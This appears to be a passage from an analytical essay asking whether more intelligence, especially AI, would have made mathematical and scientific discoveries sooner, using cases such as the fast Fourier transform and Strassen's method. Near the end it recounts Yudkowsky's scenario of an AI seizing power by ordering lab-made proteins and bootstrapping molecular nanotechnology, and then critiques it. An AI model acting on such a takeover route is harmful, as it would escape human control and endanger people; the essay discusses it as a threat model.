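| All conjectures, Hisano and Sornette's rate | somebody poses the conjecture | 39% |
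| Solved conjectures only, Hisano and Sornette's model | somebody poses the conjecture | 78% |

But Potter's sample contains only inventions that somebody made, so it should be compared with solved conjectures only. The difference then disappears, or even reverses.

The delays are also measured from different starting points. An invention's delay starts when its parts are available, whether or not anyone wants it. A conjecture's delay starts when somebody asks the question, which may be long before the tools for a proof exist, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Measured this way, the delay for Karatsuba's method would be one week, starting from Kolmogorov's conjecture. Conjecture data therefore don't capture delays that occurred because nobody had asked the question.

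A proper comparison would take a broad sample of theorems and date everything each proof requires, much as Potter did for inventions. Lean's library records which earlier results each of its proofs uses, so a computer could do part of the work. But the dates would apply to the proofs that people chose to put into Lean, and an easier proof may have been possible long before.

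## Whether the delays show that more intelligence would have brought the discoveries sooner

Surveys can show how long discoveries were delayed, but how much a better thinker could have shortened each delay depends on what was missing, which varied a lot from case to case.

| Discovery | Delay | Main lag | What was missing | What would have supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier transform | 160 years | recognition | readers, and computers until about 1953 | a literature search, or reinvention |
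| Karatsuba's multiplication | 323 years | discovery | the question, and long numbers to multiply | someone asking whether n² steps are necessary |
| Strassen's multiplication | 110 years | discovery | the question, and large matrices to multiply | Karatsuba's example and a week or two of computer time |
| 4-by-4 matrices with 47 or 48 multiplications | 52 to 54 years | discovery | search methods, computing power and a reward | more effort and faster machines |
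| Upper bound of 9/4 on ω | 46 years | discovery | an idea | a different starting calculation |
| Whole-number multiplication below n log n | at most 7 years | discovery | the expectation that it was possible | searching in the unpopular direction |
| Spanning trees in linear time | up to 26 years | discovery | an idea for the proof | insight |
| Riemann hypothesis | perhaps 10 to 40 years | discovery | recent tools, then a link between distant fields | breadth and insight |
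| Erdős problems already solved in print | up to about 45 years | recognition | readers | searching by meaning instead of by keyword |

The cases aren't a fair sample, but a missing idea was clearly the main obstacle in only two or three of them.

### The argument for slack

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that more intelligence would speed up discovery in biology. He wants people to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He thinks the returns are high for biology's major techniques, and that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold if there were many more talented, creative researchers. One of his reasons is that these discoveries often "could have been made" years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial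 immune system. He writes that it had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

The argument has three premises:

1. The ingredients of many important discoveries were available years before anyone made them.
2. What was lacking in those years was somebody able to put the ingredients together.
3. Many more discoveries of this kind are waiting today. Amodei guesses that there are hundreds in biology.

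The mathematical cases support the first premise better than CRISPR does. Researchers noticed CRISPR's repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but nobody knew they belonged to an immune system. In 2005 several groups saw that the pieces between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and an experiment confirmed the immune function in 2007. In 2012 biochemists showed that they could direct one of the system's enzymes to cut DNA at a chosen place. Much of those 25 years therefore went on experiments and on sequencing viruses. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed the function, but couldn't have matched the pieces to viruses whose DNA hadn't been sequenced.

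In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) describes theoretical mathematics as limited only by how fast its researchers think. He contrasts it with high-energy physics, where researchers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for particle accelerators.

Faster thinking helps a mathematician who is already working on a problem solve it sooner, but it does less to speed up the field as a whole. In 1900, for example, thinking speed was not what delayed Karatsuba's method, because no one was working on it.

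In November 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes improving AI. This prediction depends on the second and third premises as well as the first.

### When people started to want the result

Most of the delay in the table did little harm, because people had no use for the results yet. We can correct for this by counting each delay from when the result became useful. For the fast Fourier transform, Karatsuba's method and Strassen's method, that was when computers became able to handle large enough problems, between about 1952 and 1960. Their delays then fall from 160, 323 and 110 years to about a decade each.

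A decade can still be expensive for people like Stockham's group at MIT, who needed a faster Fourier transform to process speech and images.

The correction also matters much less for the theoretical results. Specialists wanted a better exponent for matrix multiplication throughout the 46 years in which the 9/4 bound was possible, and they wanted a linear-time method for spanning trees just as steadily. They valued such results whether or not anyone would ever run the algorithms. The argument for slack is strongest in these cases, though an earlier discovery would have had almost no practical value.

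### Skill or many attempts

Amodei's first reason for expecting high returns to intelligence is that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often more than one each. He takes this as a sign of skill, because random search would spread the successes more evenly.

Several advances in fast algorithms also came from the same people. Strassen found the seven products, co-developed the 1971 method for multiplying whole numbers, and invented the laser method and the asymptotic spectrum. Winograd found the 1968 trick, proved that six products are too few, and helped prove the 1990 bound.

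How strongly repeated success indicates exceptional ability depends on how many people were trying. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers make 100 discoveries purely by luck. About five researchers will make more than one, and the chance that anyone makes four is below 1%. With only 50 researchers, the average is two each, and about seven people will make four or more. The number of people working seriously on fast multiplication around 1970 was probably closer to 50 than to 1,000. Early success also brings a researcher better students, more time and earlier access to new problems. Repeated success in this field is therefore only weak evidence of exceptional ability, although nobody would seriously suggest that Strassen was just lucky.

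The opposite view is that discoveries come from many attempts, so that more people would do as well as better ones. Yudkowsky argues against this for science in general. He thinks that an extra decade has been worth much more to science than extra researchers, and offers a chess match as an illustration. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a team in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. They played far better than the best of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. (He was reading the team's online discussions, which Yudkowsky later admitted weakens the example.)

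The chess game against Kasparov is a poor comparison for mathematics. His opponents had to agree on every move, so a brilliant suggestion was useless unless thousands of weaker players recognised it. In mathematics, one person's correct proof is enough, however many others fail, and a computer can now check it. Having more people should therefore help more in mathematics than it did against Kasparov.

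They can't be the whole explanation of AI's recent successes, though. OpenAI's model averaged about three hours of thinking for each published result, and some of those results were on problems that whole communities had worked on for years. Those communities had already made plenty of ordinary attempts, so the model must have had better ideas per attempt, known more, or both. It also failed on about nine questions in ten, so the number of questions mattered.

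### Four kinds of help

"More intelligence" can mean several things, and Amodei's picture of powerful AI combines them. He imagines a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs in millions of copies. A system built like today's language models would also have been trained on far more text than any person has read.

Deeper insight means seeing what others with the same knowledge have missed. Two examples seem to be the gap in the middle of a polynomial product, which led to the 9/4 bound, and the plus and minus signs in Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Another hundred competent specialists might still have missed both.

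More hours of thought, even from copies of an ordinary good mathematician, would have been enough for many of the neglected Erdős problems, and perhaps for the lower bound on multiplying 3-by-3 matrices, which few people had a reason to work on. With better recall of the literature, anyone who needed a fast Fourier transform in 1953 would have found Danielson and Lanczos's 1942 paper. More computing would have helped most with the schemes for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices.

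Intelligence, computing power and access to earlier work can often replace one another. Someone could have reached Strassen's formulas by insight, or by running a simple search on a large computer in 1960. An engineer who didn't know the fast Fourier transform could look it up or work it out.

An AI model that solves an old problem combines insight, long hours, an enormous memory and a lot of computing, so its success doesn't show which of these earlier researchers lacked. A cleaner test would use a language model trained only on texts from before 1953. Researchers could describe Garwin's helium problem to it and see whether it found a fast transform, then repeat the test with the 1942 paper included. If it succeeded only the second time, that would show that earlier researchers were held back by not having read the paper.

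### Thinking ten times as fast

A small model shows how much the type of lag matters. Let D be the discovery lag, R the recognition lag and A the adoption lag. If thinking becomes k times as fast, and this shortens only the discovery lag, the total delay falls from D + R + A to

D/k + R + A.

Here are three cases with k = 10. The adoption lag for Strassen's method is approximate and ends with the Cray implementation of 1990. The delay for the fast Fourier transform is counted from Clairaut's formula of 1754.

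| Case | Discovery lag | Other lags | Total | Total with k = 10 | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 9/4 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Strassen's method | 110 | 21 | 131 | 32 | 4.1 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 51 | 162 | 213 | 167 | 1.3 |

Even infinitely fast thinking would leave 162 years in the last row. In computing, this limit is called Amdahl's law. If one part of a program takes 90% of the running time, speeding up the rest can't save more than 10% of the total.

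In one respect, the model overstates the benefit of faster thinking, because it divides the whole discovery lag by k, including years when nobody was looking. Karatsuba's method had a discovery lag of 323 years, but the search that found it took a week. If intelligence speeds up only the search, thinking ten times as fast saves about six days. To save more, intelligence must also lead people to ask new questions. Cleverer people may well do that, but being quick at answering questions doesn't guarantee it.

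The model is also wrong about the history. It implies that if the fast Fourier transform had been discovered in 1759 instead of 1805, it would have come into regular use in 1921, when people still calculated by hand. The arrival of computers did much to end the long wait, and an earlier discovery wouldn't have made them arrive sooner. So in this case, faster thinking in the eighteenth century would probably have saved no time.

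Faster thinking in the 1950s could have brought the method sooner, because computers existed by then and people who needed the method could have worked it out for themselves.

### Reinventing a lost idea

If a capable person who needs a forgotten method can always reinvent it, then a recognition lag is less of an obstacle than the model implies, because a fast thinker doesn't have to wait for someone to find the original paper.

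Researchers sometimes rediscover methods that others found earlier. Welch and Hockney rediscovered the fast Fourier transform, and Prim and Dijkstra rediscovered Jarník's method for spanning trees.

But some very capable people needed the transform and didn't reinvent it, including Tukey in 1953 and later Stockham's group. Others probably gave up and left no record, while people who reinvent a method tend to mention it later. The known reinventions therefore make the transform look easier to reinvent than it was.

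About a decade passed between the first practical computers and the cluster of reinventions in the early 1960s. If thinking ten times as fast had cut the twelve years after 1953 to about one, programmers would have had the method by 1954, eleven years sooner. Yet the simple model implies that more intelligence could hardly have shortened that delay.

To reinvent a better method, someone must also suspect that one exists. A person who takes the slow method for granted will buy a faster computer instead. Karatsuba's and Strassen's results made algorithm designers much more likely to suspect that better methods exist.

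Faster discovery could also lengthen the recognition lag. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as unreadable to humans. A mathematician who reads 100 lines of Lean an hour would need 19 working weeks for the short version and about 85 years for the long one. Computers have confirmed that the theorem is true, but other mathematicians can't reuse an idea in the proof until a person or another AI system has extracted it. OpenAI's collection adds more than 700 manuscripts that need to be read. If AI systems do most of the reading as well, this new lag may be short.

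### Whether the good ideas are running out

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, present evidence that research effort keeps rising while each researcher achieves less. In their best-known example, maintaining the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If this pattern holds generally, a large increase in intelligence may produce only a modest increase in discoveries.

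The size of the decline depends on the measure. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on an earlier version of the paper, asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Twenty doublings multiply the density by about a million, so if one counts components instead of doublings, 18 times as many researchers now achieve an increase about a million times as large. Neither measure is obviously right for theorems, since proving a theorem is not a matter of percentage growth.

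A slowdown in progress doesn't always mean that a field is running out of ideas, as matrix multiplication shows. For 36 years specialists got smaller and smaller improvements from the laser method, and an economist plotting their progress would have concluded that few ideas were left. Then a fairly elementary idea improved the bound far more than all that work had. The specialists had been exhausting only one kind of idea. This is only one case, though, and most stalled fields may have little left to find.

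Slack can also run out because overlooked ideas form a backlog. Suppose that 100 discoveries become feasible every year and each waits 30 years on average, so that about 3,000 are waiting at any time and people make 100 a year. If people start thinking ten times as fast and the average wait falls to three years, they make about 3,600 discoveries in the next ten years instead of 1,000, and about 1,090 in the ten years after that. The rate then settles back to 100 a year, because the faster thinking brings discoveries forward by an average of 27 years only once.

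The speed-up lasts longer if each discovery makes the next one feasible. A chain of ten discoveries takes 300 years if each is delayed by 30 years, but 30 years if each is delayed by three. Mathematics has many such chains, including the series of ever faster methods for multiplying whole numbers.

The burst may well fade in the economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) expects a surge in AI's abilities to raise economic growth and chip density more at first than later, because evidence on both suggests that the same percentage rate of progress gets harder to sustain.

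### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to a different part of the argument. They separate AI methods from the applications people build with them and from the adoption of those applications, and they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that this would be so even if AI's abilities kept improving quickly. It gives the example of air traffic control, a slow institution that still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

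Safety is one reason for the delay. The Deep View quotes them as saying that people who predict criminal or insurance risks still use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because nobody can test a complicated model in every situation that might arise. In the lag model, all of this delay is part of A, which faster thinking doesn't reduce.

One reply, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. That seems logically right, but it gives no reason to expect adoption to speed up.

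A better reply, at least for algorithms, comes from their history. Programmers adopted the fast Fourier transform quickly because it made impractical calculations easy, and they have mostly ignored Strassen's method because it saves little and loses accuracy. In both cases the speed of adoption roughly matched the benefit. Programmers can add a better algorithm to a widely used software library, and the library's users get it with the next update. Other mathematicians can use a theorem as soon as they trust and understand it.

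Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger for a new drug or a new way of directing aircraft. It also doesn't contradict the claim about discovery, since a society could make discoveries ten times as fast and still take decades to use them.

### From theorems to decisive technologies

Some writers expect faster research to lead quickly to technologies that could decide who holds power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress happening in a few years, and includes new weapons of mass destruction among the dangers. The mathematical results of 2026 make this easier to imagine. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will see that proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. If AI can do that, it might seem sure to manage easier kinds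 of invention too.

However, inventions can be slowed by things other than intellectual difficulty. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. These limit someone building a weapon much more than someone proving a theorem, who can ignore almost all of them.

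Yudkowsky's paper gives an unusually concrete example of how an AI could use its intelligence to gain power. The AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses those proteins to build better molecular machinery, and soon has molecular nanotechnology, meaning factories that assemble things atom by atom. One argument he sets out is that if protein structure prediction can be solved by thinking alone, nanotechnology is "liable to follow very soon thereafter".

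DeepMind's AlphaFold took the first step in 2020, when it largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins. Six years later, nobody has built a molecular factory, which suggests that the remaining steps are large. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and he had in mind a general intelligence that would plan those steps itself. But even the first step required experiments as well as thinking, since AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century.

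The atomic bomb is the clearest historical example of a decisive technology that grew out of theory. Yudkowsky recounts how Enrico Fermi calculated that his pile of uranium and graphite would start a chain reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. The theory spared Fermi much dangerous trial and error, but he still needed the uranium and graphite. The bomb took another two and a half years, and about four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. A cleverer way to separate uranium might have saved much of that money, but it would still have needed a factory.

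Jones's model gives a rough idea of how much such bottlenecks matter. It treats research as a set of tasks that can't fully replace one another. In his central case, the tasks combine like steps done one after another, and a well-run laboratory spends a third of its budget on the steps that take a third of the time. If machines already do those steps and become infinitely good at them, the steps take no time, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. Their third of the budget can then go to the remaining steps, which also become 1.5 times as fast. Progress is therefore 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that better machines can achieve in this case.

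The gains are larger when AI takes over work that people do now:

| What becomes infinitely productive | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of the human ones | 4 times |
| Half of the machine tasks and 90% of the human ones | about 18 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of the human ones | 225 times |

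The fourth row uses the same formula but assumes that AI does not speed up the other half of the machine tasks, such as running particle accelerators or growing cells. This assumption alone reduces 225 to 18. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly all the tasks are thinking, but possibly modest ones in drug development.

His estimate of how strongly the tasks limit one another is based on teams of human researchers, and could be wrong for AI. But his own subject, economics, has a good example of such limits. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has improved far less than that since they got computers.

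Yudkowsky has two replies to arguments of this kind. The first is that once thinking is cheap, people will spend their money on removing other bottlenecks, for example by building faster instruments. The second is that most laboratories close at night, which they wouldn't do if instruments were the bottleneck. The first reply is sound, although he concedes that building new instruments is slow compared with rewriting a program. The second is weaker, because many experiments continue overnight. Amodei, who has worked in biology, also points out that cell cultures can take days or weeks, with no obvious way to hurry them.

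Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up biology about tenfold, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Even a tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, and a government that had it for five years before its rivals might gain a decisive lead. But the forecast is based on Amodei's judgement of biology. The long wait for Strassen's formulas adds almost no support for it, because Strassen needed neither a factory nor a clinical trial to get his result.

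The inference from mathematics works best for software. An AI system that finds a better way to train AI can test it on existing computers, although large tests take a lot of them. Someone who found a fast method for breaking a widely used cipher could start reading other people's messages the same day.
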